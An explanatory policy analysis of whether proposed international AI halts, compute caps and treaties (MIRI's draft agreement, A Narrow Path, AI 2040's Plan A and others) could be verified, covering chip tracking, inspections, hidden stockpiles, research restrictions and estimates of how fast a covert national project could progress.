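# What happens to AI halt, compute-cap and treaty plans if compliance cannot be verified

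## What the plans would forbid and what verification must show

Several groups that study the risks of advanced AI want governments to agree to stop, or at least limit, the development of more capable systems. Their main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which they think nobody yet knows how to make safe. Some propose a halt, which would end all training of more capable AI, usually by banning training above a very low limit on computing power. Others propose a compute cap, which would let development continue below a stated limit that the parties can change over time. Under either plan, each government would give up development that its rivals might secretly continue, so each would want evidence that the others are complying. Verification means gathering that evidence, and is a separate problem from enforcement, which means responding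 to a breach.

### Why the plans control chips

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, and one arithmetic operation is a FLOP. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision common in training. An H100-equivalent is any hardware with the same peak performance. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP or FLOP/s above which an agreement bans an activity or requires a licence or monitoring.

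Sixteen H100s working at half their peak speed would take about two weeks to complete 10²² FLOP and about four years to complete 10²⁴. Ten thousand H100s working at the same rate would take a little over two days to complete 10²⁴ FLOP and about six years to complete 10²⁷.

Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to count than algorithms and data, which are easy to copy. Frontier AI development (work on the most capable models) takes thousands of chips, and very few firms make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all of those chips and dominates their packaging, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory they need. A verifier who watches a handful of factories can therefore count nearly every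 new AI chip.

Counting chips is not enough to limit AI capabilities, because algorithms keep getting more efficient. By one estimate of the historical trend, the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a compute limit left unchanged for four years would end up permitting capabilities that required about 80 times as much computing when it was set. Some of the plans therefore restrict research as well as hardware.

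### The plans and their limits

Five published plans recur in this debate.

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligence as a probable cause of human extinction, has drafted a treaty for a halt. Its text, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, puts the United States and China at the head of a coalition that would stop large training runs and restrict AI research, potentially for decades.
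- *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, combines licences for developers and large training runs with an outright ban above a higher limit.
- *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, has the same two levels, with more generous limits on processing speed.
- *Building the Pause Button* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, concentrates on the hardware. Its measures include caps on chip production and export controls on chips and on the machines that make them.
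- *AI 2040: Plan A* comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes an international deal to slow AI development.

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds from the first four. Plan A is not among the proposals they compared.

| Plan | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring of training above | Ban on processing speed above | Licence or monitoring of hardware above |
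|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none given | 16 H100-equivalents |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

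The three figures in MIRI's row of the table match those in its own text, where the last one means that nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten also record a lower MIRI threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for banning post-training, which is further training of an existing model.

The compute thresholds of the strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of a thousand, and existing models fall between them. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. MIRI's draft would forbid training either model again. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would allow a training run with about 200 times the compute used for gpt-oss-120B.

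A limit on total FLOP applies to training, whereas a limit on processing speed applies to any use of the hardware, including inference. The difference matters if somebody has already trained a dangerous model, because the harm then comes from running it. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft concentrates on training and that controls on inference would be more invasive, which is one of their reasons for wanting the halt to begin before such a model exists.

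### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that somebody must control any capacity large enough to violate the agreement. They split the work into three tasks.

1. Stop declared chips from being misused. These are chips whose existence and location a party has reported. Inspectors, cameras, power measurements or devices on the chip itself have to show that a data center is doing what its owner claims, for example running a permitted model and not training a new one. If all else fails, the verifiers can have the power cut.
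2. Stop new chips from escaping control. Verifiers follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored building, and governments halt production at any factory where they cannot do this.
3. Find hidden capacity: the chips that already existed when the agreement began and that nobody declared.

Verification must cover new chips, declared data centers and hidden stockpiles, because a government could cheat through a gap in any one of them. Even with perfect records of every chip, inspectors could miss a banned model being trained inside a declared data center that they think is serving chatbots. Even with perfect monitoring of declared data centers, they could miss a few trucks a month carrying chips from the factory to an unknown address. And if a large stock of chips was already in a bunker when the treaty came into force, a covert project could go ahead even if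 chip tracking and data center monitoring both worked flawlessly. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small a share of the world's total they are.

Success at one task can make another easier. If no new chips escape oversight, the search for hidden capacity has to succeed only once, at the start, because the hidden stock cannot grow. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first task to fail as the computing needed for a violation shrinks, with detection getting much harder below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. In their survey of the proposals, they credit only two of the four plans in the table, MIRI's draft and *A Narrow Path*, with any measure for finding undeclared facilities. They find measures for only the other two tasks in *Keep the Future Human* and *Building the Pause Button*.

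The analysis covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards, and it does not address how the United States and China would check each other's domestic policing.

### How good verification has to be

Any method of checking can miss a real violation or raise a false alarm about an innocent site. Making a method more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, which can far outnumber real detections when violations are rare. Suppose inspectors screen 10,000 buildings, one of which hides a banned cluster, with a method that flags 95% of real clusters and wrongly flags 1% of innocent buildings. They will probably flag the cluster, but also about 100 innocent buildings. Each false alarm leads to an intrusive inspection on some country's territory or a wrong accusation. Governments that get used to wrong accusations may also start to dismiss correct ones.

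Arms-control negotiators faced this problem long ago and accepted imperfect verification. In 1988, Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, gave the US Senate a widely used definition during the debate on the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles. He said verification was good enough if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Under this standard, called adequate verification, small breaches may go undetected.

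Detection is "early enough" if the time to detect a violation plus the time to respond is shorter than the time the violator needs to finish. If verifiers had a 10% chance each month of noticing a covert project, they would have a 72% chance of catching it within a year but only 47% within six months, and they would still need time to respond. The same inspections can therefore be adequate for a slow project but not for a fast one. Scher and colleagues discuss this problem as breakout time. Their draft lets existing chips keep running permitted models, so a state could seize its own data centers and start training quickly. Destroying the chips and the chip factories might extend the delay to a decade or more. They chose the cheaper option of keeping them, and are "optimistic" that strong verification and the political will to enforce would make up for the shorter warning.

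It is harder to say which breaches matter. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the quantity from which a state might make a bomb, and tries to detect the diversion of that much in time. AI has no equivalent threshold because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, as Scher and colleagues admit, and falling compute requirements would change the figure anyway. They therefore set the limits conservatively, which gives verifiers a margin for error. Someone with 17 H100s in a basement would be breaking the rules but would still need nearly four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could miss many such violations without missing a catastrophic one, as long as 10²⁴ FLOP is in fact below the dangerous level.

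### The politics as of December 2026

There is no binding international limit on AI training or computing power. But during 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies began asking for a slowdown, and some made verification a condition.

On June 4, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In its statement, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It also thinks that even detecting a violation, which is less demanding than verifying compliance, is much harder for AI than for other technologies. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose inputs, and whoever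 continues in secret could take the lead. Anthropic cites the same missile treaty as a sign that verification is possible in principle, but concedes that such regimes took decades to build.

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an immediate slowdown. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly endorsed the call.

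They endorsed something much weaker than a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "pacing" does not mean halting training or technical progress. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the access of an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He called the evaluators the key step for verifying any such commitment. They would help with the first of the three tasks at companies that let them in, but they could not find a data center that nobody had told them about.

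Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to the Associated Press article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). The easiest would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, a "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successors harder still, and a full pause the hardest. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the reporters that even a slowdown, though possible in theory, would need a degree of coordination between countries that she considers "highly unrealistic" at present.

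Governments have so far taken only voluntary steps. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September is a domestic arrangement, and the United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised some outside testing and shared warnings of serious incidents, but the agreement has no deadlines or common limit on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to work out a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

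At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. The AI Futures Project replied the next day with *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which argued that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal such as Plan A or MIRI's draft. The group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

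## The case that a halt can be verified if governments want it

MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty for a halt, knows that the political will for it does not exist yet. The team makes a conditional claim: if world leaders feared superintelligence enough to want a halt, they could also check that nobody was cheating. Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would have been technically sufficient at the time of writing, though later advances in AI could weaken it. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

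1. Leaders who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever builds it, will accept inspections that they would normally refuse.
2. AI chips come from so few factories that inspectors can track nearly all the new ones.
3. Older chips are harder to find, but anyone hiding them has to get past sales records, satellites, informants and inspectors. Each of these can fail, but all of them together probably won't.
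4. Some chips will escape anyway. The team expects too few to support a serious project, and their number should fall as they wear out.

### Gathering and watching the chips

Under Article V of the draft, each government has 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory, bring it into a declared site and register it. Governments update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, which stops anyone from writing chips off on paper and repairing them in secret. Owners keep their property. Large data centers can mostly stay where they are, but smaller clusters may have to move into bigger buildings, where their owners would use them remotely.

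How easily foreign verifiers could find a cluster depends heavily on its size. Scher and colleagues give these estimates:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to complete 10²⁴ FLOP | Target date for registration | Value of satellite images | Value of power monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | day 1 | high | high |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 | high | high |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 | some | little or none |
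| 100 | 117 days | day 100 | little or none | little or none |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 | little or none | little or none |

(The times are half those in the previous section because the team assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast.)

The chips in a 100,000-H100 data center draw about 70 megawatts, so the site needs transmission lines that are visible to satellites. Someone could disguise the site as another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so the team suggests sending inspectors to the world's smelters. For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, verifiers would depend more on sales records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers. Article V of the treaty requires every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be on the register within 120 days, but the team's own timetable leaves the smallest ones until the second year.

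Under Article VI, inspectors would follow new chips from the processor and memory factories to a declared site. They could install cameras and count components at each stage, including defective ones. The 1987 missile treaty set a precedent by letting inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes x-raying vehicles as they left. The United States and China would both have to consent to any sale of chip-making machines, because a country could otherwise join the treaty, build factories and then leave. The two governments could also cap annual chip production to prevent stockpiling. China has its own emerging chip industry, so the supply chain is less narrow than it looks, but the team still considers monitoring quite feasible.

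Article VII covers what the declared chips are doing. Inspectors on site use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic, and they can rerun a declared job to see whether it matches its description. They can also limit what the hardware can do. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data center with slow cables could run existing models but not train large new ones. If inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off.

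The team's argument relies heavily on that last rule. By the estimate the team uses, secure monitoring devices built into the chips are probably two to five years away, but checking that a machine has no power takes no new technology. Governments would lose the use of their chips in the meantime, and they might accept that if they were frightened enough.

### Restricting research

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, because better algorithms would weaken the compute limits. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on distributed training, where one model is trained across many separate sites, because distributed training would help people avoid the monitored facilities. Medical AI, robotics for specific tasks and other narrow applications stay legal. The treaty's technical body would decide which restricted research may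 continue under supervision and which is banned.

The draft has three main ways of checking this.

- **Auditors inside firms.** The United States and China would place auditors in organisations that could easily return to banned work. OpenAI, for example, might go on selling its existing models while auditors confirmed that it was not developing better ones. The US nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant.
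- **A list of approved techniques.** Anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to submit all the code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing, and the code could use only methods on the list, which would start with the major known ones. An unlisted method would be evidence that somebody had done banned research.
- **Attention to key researchers.** Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to progress at the frontier. Governments would interview researchers and keep track of where they work.

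The list of techniques also makes secret research less useful. A covert group might invent a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would need a large hidden cluster to test the idea at scale, because it could not use the large monitored data centers.

The case for watching a few hundred people is weaker. A member of the team guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped frontier work, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate. Progress has historically been threefold each year, so a third of that rate would still mean a gain of about 44% a year, or nearly 40-fold over a decade. A halt meant to last for decades would have to restrain many more than 500 people.

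The team also admits that it has no good working definition of restricted research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) leaves that question aside and catalogues 28 mechanisms that might help with verification, from automated code review to sting operations. Some, such as interviews and whistleblower programmes, could start quickly, while others need years of development. But it is hard to see how an auditor or a code-checking program could enforce a restriction that nobody has defined, and a vague rule would let a government deny breaking it.

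Small experiments are another problem. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. The draft lets people keep clusters twice that size unmonitored, and he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. He still thinks a ban is worth pursuing, because most people obey the law and because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which ones are useful. He expects a ban to cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

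Verification gets harder once AI systems do the research themselves. In August 2025 the team thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. By June 2026, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. A covert project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but few or no human experts, so watching the experts would no longer reveal much. Verifiers would have to read what models were writing at the monitored sites, and would see nothing at hidden ones. However, Scher notes that intensive surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people. The team cites the automation of research as a main reason to sign an agreement soon.

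### Whistleblowers and challenge inspections

Article X is meant to detect activity that governments don't declare. Each party uses its own satellites and intelligence services, and promises not to interfere with anyone else's. Whistleblowers get confidential channels and an offer of asylum for themselves and their families, and employers cannot enforce secrecy agreements that forbid them to report a violation.

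If the coalition has credible information about a suspicious site, it can order a challenge inspection. The host country has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and during that time officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country can face up to 20 such inspections a year.

A serious weakness of the draft is that a challenge inspection requires consensus in the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory, and they are the two countries most able to run a covert project. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the team's model, does not let the host refuse a challenge inspection, according to Scher, although no state has ever requested one. A veto would look suspicious, and the other government could respond to it, but that government still would not know what was in the building.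 Negotiators could fix this by changing the voting rule. If they refused, that would be fairly good evidence against the team's assumption that frightened leaders will accept intrusive inspection.

### What would escape

The team thinks governments could find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones. Nobody knows how many would stay hidden. The one team member who has offered a number guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, and says it is a guess. Some of these would be chips that people hid before the agreement, and others might be gaming cards that people bought up and modified.

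A range that wide doesn't show that the leak is small enough. Even 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in a day or two, so the team must be assuming that a dangerous system would need far more compute than that, or that research restrictions would keep the best methods out of reach. Whether a dangerous system would need that much is a separate question. The upper end of the range is also large compared with the 100,000 to 1 million H100s that the team estimates smugglers have already taken into China.

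Chips wear out, but the team knows of no good estimate of how fast, and an unused stockpile should last longer than one running day and night. If 10% of the hidden chips failed each year, a stock of 100,000 would shrink to about 35,000 in a decade, but an 11% annual improvement in algorithms would cancel out that loss. So the claim that the danger shrinks with time depends on the research restrictions, which are the least developed part of the plan.

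### Support from the Oxford Martin report

In July 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Verification for International AI Governance*, a long study of the same problem by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They deliberately made the task hard by assuming that distributed training would work with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to regulate even that work.

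They concluded that nobody could verify rules on data center computations in 2025, but that governments probably could after a few years of serious effort, using five years as the benchmark. Their method relies on cryptographic commitments, short strings of characters that tie a data center to a particular set of code and data without revealing either. The owner later sends the code and data to a neutral data center that both sides have built and guard together. Software there confirms that they match the commitment and tests whether the computation followed the rules, without showing either government the other's secrets. Some AI chips already have security features that could produce the commitments, and new devices attached to the network could also do so.

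This supports MIRI's position, because the main objection to inspecting military data centers is that inspectors would learn too much. The support isn't fully independent, since Aaron Scher of MIRI is one of the report's many authors, and it comes with several conditions.

The most obvious requirement is political will, without which Harack and colleagues expect AI computations to remain largely unverifiable. Somebody also has to develop, inspect and install the equipment, starting at least a year, and perhaps several years, before full-scale verification. If governments signed a treaty in a crisis, they would at first have to rely on human inspectors and switched-off chips, much as MIRI proposes.

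The optimistic finding also covers only data centers that the verifiers know about. A government can show what a declared site is doing but has great difficulty showing that no other site exists. Intelligence services can look for hidden sites. Keeping careful count of the world's chips also helps, because the more of them inspectors have located, the fewer can be at hidden sites. Harack and colleagues treat these methods as ways to limit cheating and don't claim that they would rule it out.

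The Oxford report is more pessimistic than MIRI about monitoring people. It calls monitoring everyone relevant "likely infeasible" and sees severe limits to interviews and whistleblowing when the stakes are high, because a government could staff a secret project with loyal employees and keep inspectors away from them. Scher, however, thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. Both could be right if even the most effective methods are not very good. But the Oxford report supports the part of MIRI's plan that covers declared chips much more than the parts that cover researchers and secret sites.

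### Does political will make verification work?

Governments that want to verify a halt could mostly do so at declared data centers and chip factories. Inspectors need permission to enter, but once they have it they can count the chips, monitor them and have them switched off if necessary. The obstacles are access, money and lost revenue, and determined governments could overcome all of them.

More money for analysts, inspections and informant rewards improves the odds of finding a secret project, especially a big one that employs hundreds of people over several years. But a government that opens every declared site reveals nothing about the sites it left off the list, and no budget will produce a detector for eight chips in an office if nobody knows how to build one.

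Combining many imperfect detection methods helps less than it might seem to, because they would not fail independently against a competent state. A military base with its own power supply, a loyal staff and chips bought through front companies could defeat several of them at once. If five methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a project and failed independently, together they would expose it 83% of the time, but correlated failures would lower that chance.

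Even if most governments want a halt to be verified, one running a covert project will spend its own money and talent on hiding it. MIRI answers that such a project makes no sense, because superintelligence would kill the cheaters along with everyone else, and that the threat of enforcement, up to military force, would deter anyone who disagreed. But if every leader were sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, there would be little cheating to detect. Verification matters most when a leader thinks the risk is perhaps one in ten, or believes that his own scientists could control the result, and worries that a rival is thinking the same. That leader might sign the treaty, welcome the inspectors and still keep a reserve of chips as insurance.

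## The case that verification can hold for about a decade

Some governments probably would keep such a reserve, and *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario setting out Plan A year by year, allows for it. The team estimates how many chips China could hide, and estimates that a secret project would need more than ten years to build dangerous AI with them. It therefore wants the deal to have served its purpose by about 2040.

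The team recommends the scenario but doesn't predict that it will happen. In the scenario, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The American government makes good decisions throughout. Other governments behave as the team thinks they really would, which includes trying to thwart the United States when that benefits them, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario.

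### How the deal works

In the story, the United States proposes the deal in 2029. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would be an improvement. Neither side trusts the other, so they spend the first year finding the chips. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, describes the main steps:

1. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them, and so do their suppliers. Within a year, the accounts cover every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents.
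2. All new training stops. Data centers may keep running existing models, but each side fits devices in the other's data centers to check that nobody is training.
3. Investigators fail to trace about 1% of chip sales. They later find half of those chips with the help of satellite images, and offer cash and an amnesty to whoever has the rest.

By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Known chips go to licensed data centers that the other side can audit, and inspectors at the factories make sure new chips go there too. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to prepare, which is more optimistic than the five-year benchmark in the Oxford Martin report. The cost is small. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, put it in the single-digit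 billions of dollars for the first equipment, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data center.

Training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling on AI capability. The two governments raise the ceiling together, at the same rate. Companies still compete, but according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, they have to publish what happens in their research data centers, including model designs, training methods and safety techniques. Customers' conversations and the weights of the best models stay private. The governments also agree to destroy the new data centers if the deal collapses.

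Around 2035, AI matches the best human experts in every field. The governments then stop raising the ceiling and spend the next five years using these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. Development towards superintelligence resumes in 2040 if the problem looks solved. If it doesn't, Kokotajlo says, the pause can go on indefinitely.

Plan A begins with a short halt and then becomes more like a compute cap, although the limit is on capability and total compute grows enormously.

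### How many chips China could hide

In its covert-project model, the team assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently. If the United States also carries out its side competently, the team's 80% interval for what China could get without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence of a violation is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, though the Americans might still have strong suspicions. The team thinks there is some chance of a larger diversion.

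In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from about 200,000 to 2.8 million of them. The team's median around the time of publication was about 1.5 million, before accounting for the chance that somebody discovers the project.

In Alexander's summary, the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Hamamoto points out that this figure is Alexander's and that the hidden share in the scenario itself is about 1%, but the estimates are so uncertain that the difference hardly matters. Either percentage makes the hidden stock sound smaller than it would look to China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute. If that share still held in 2029, hiding 1.4% of the world's total would mean hiding about 11% of China's. With the same skill,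 the United States could hide more chips than China because it has more, and China would want an estimate of American cheating before it signed.

Smuggling offers a rough check on the model. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is about 3% of the roughly 20 million in the world, more than twice the top of the team's interval, though it would be only about 0.3% of the scenario's 200 million. These smugglers only had to get past export controls, which are much weaker than a joint register of every chip, and indictments and press investigations still exposed nearly 300,000 of the chips. The team's interval is plausible only if enforcement becomes much better than it was in 2025.

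### How a small share becomes a slow project

In the scenario's cheating branch, China has about 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents, a third of the team's median estimate. When the deal begins, the world has 200 million H100-equivalents, and about half of them are used for AI research. The hidden project therefore has about one for every 200 that were being used for AI research.

A reader of the branch worked out that the project would reach top-expert AI around 2043 and superintelligence around 2044, and asked why it needed more than ten years for work that the leading companies were about to finish in one. The AI Futures Project replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and that the project in the branch has very little of it.

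A simplified calculation shows how much this reply depends on algorithms. Suppose the remaining work would take 100 million chips one year. With 500,000 chips it would take 200 years if nothing improved. But if algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, the hidden chips accomplish more every year, and the project finishes after *T* years, where (*g*^*T* − 1) / ln *g* = 200. For other stocks of chips, the 200 changes in proportion. The team's own model is more detailed, but this version gives the following times:

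| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world total | No improvement | 1.4 times a year | 2 times a year | 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 500 years | 15 years | 8 years | 6 years |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 200 years | 13 years | 7 years | 5 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 67 years | 9 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 36 years | 8 years | 5 years | 3 years |

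The efficiency available to the project has to grow about 1.4-fold a year to match the 13 years in the cheating branch. Historically, efficiency has grown an estimated threefold a year, and at that rate the project would finish in about five years. At 1.4-fold growth, hiding 14 times as many chips only halves the time. Holding for a decade therefore depends on the assumptions that progress needs a lot of computing and that most algorithmic gains never reach the cheaters.

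The estimate also depends on whose work the covert project has to repeat. The team estimates the gap between a covert project and one of the leading labs before the deal at about 30-fold. If the project only had to match one lab's year of work, the same formula would give about seven years at 1.4-fold improvement.

A stock of 500,000 H100s is small only by the standards of 2029. At half their peak speed, these chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the training limit in *A Narrow Path*, in about six weeks.

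### Why Plan A limits algorithms and lets computing grow

A cheater can copy a published algorithm but not a data center. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team's reply to a critic who works at an AI lab, adds that governments can switch off chips but nobody can undo the discovery of an algorithm. Regulators in the scenario therefore steer companies towards using more computing power instead of finding better algorithms. By 2034 the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents, according to Hamamoto, and the 500,000 hidden ones have fallen from one in 400 of the world's total to one in 120,000.

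The plan also requires companies to publish their research, which seems to give cheaters the research they need. The team thinks publication will slow discovery, because a company has less reason to pay for a new algorithm that its rivals can use at once. But researchers have often published for prestige, and openness could attract them. A commenter in the team's discussion thread reports that Romeo Dean, who led the verification research, accepted this point on a podcast and said that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. The team says the plan could work with less transparency.

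Publishing weights would be much more dangerous. *A short summary of AI 2040* notes that only two months separate top-expert AI from superintelligence in the scenario's default forecast. A covert project that obtained an expert-level model could skip most of its decade of work. Alexander describes data centers with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and guards who search people for USB drives. The ten-year estimate depends on these precautions working.

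Some evidence suggests that published algorithms would help a small project less than a large one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design. Switching to the Transformer helped as much as having six times the compute at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 28 times the compute at 10¹⁷ FLOP. But both experiments are tiny compared with what 500,000 H100s could run, so they are weak evidence about which improvements would be out of the project's reach. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the case for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence shaky, and says automated researchers might find ways around the bottleneck.

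### Why the deal has a deadline

Alexander gives three reasons for finishing within a decade or two. First, treaties break down. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Second, hidden projects make progress. Third, chips and algorithms improve until somebody can train a dangerous AI on a university department's hardware, and inspectors would then have to find every small cluster in the world.

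The same simplified numbers give a rough estimate of when that last problem might arrive. The computing requirement would have to fall 100,000-fold before 1,000 H100-equivalents could do in a year what first took 100 million. That would take about 10 years at the historical rate and 34 years at 1.4-fold a year. Cheaper chips would bring the date forward. Alexander thinks governments could slow the process with little sacrifice, but that stopping it might take a general economic slowdown or measures that look authoritarian.

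The team's best guess is that a covert project like the one in the scenario would have about a 10% chance of reaching top-expert AI undetected before 2040. The other 90% includes undetected projects that are too slow, since the project in the cheating branch isn't due to reach that level until 2043. The estimate therefore doesn't mean that inspectors would catch nine projects out of ten.

The team is more worried about politics. It estimates about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by 2040. At a constant rate, that is about 7% a year, or 75% over two decades. Better inspections would do little to stop a government from openly withdrawing.

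These estimates all assume that somebody adopts the plan. Rodriguez and Cox report odds of 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it, while Hamamoto reports estimates of 3% to 15% from five of Plan A's authors. Even with the plan in place, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. His co-author Eli Lifland gives a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI.

### Objections to the model

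Several critics think that somebody will find a far more efficient way to train AI. One notes that the human brain is commonly estimated to run at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the speed of one H100. If an algorithm could learn as efficiently as a brain, 1.5 million hidden chips would be far more than enough. The team answers that this is why it restricts algorithms, and one reply in the discussion adds that people have pursued brain-like designs for a long time without success. Their failure is reasonable evidence against a breakthrough in any given year, but weaker evidence against one in a decade when millions of expert-level AIs are available to do research, even if monitors try to keep them from working on more efficient training methods.

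Another critic doubts that regulators can slow algorithmic progress much. He imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a training method. Its model seems slightly cleverer than before, foreign regulators take months to respond, and by then several rivals have copied the method. He expects this kind of regulation to slow progress by a factor of two at most. Halving the historical rate would mean about 1.7-fold improvement a year. By the simplified formula, a project with 500,000 chips would then need eight or nine years, and one with 1.5 million chips would need between six and seven. The first figure is close to the team's estimate of a decade, but the second would let a project finish well before 2040.

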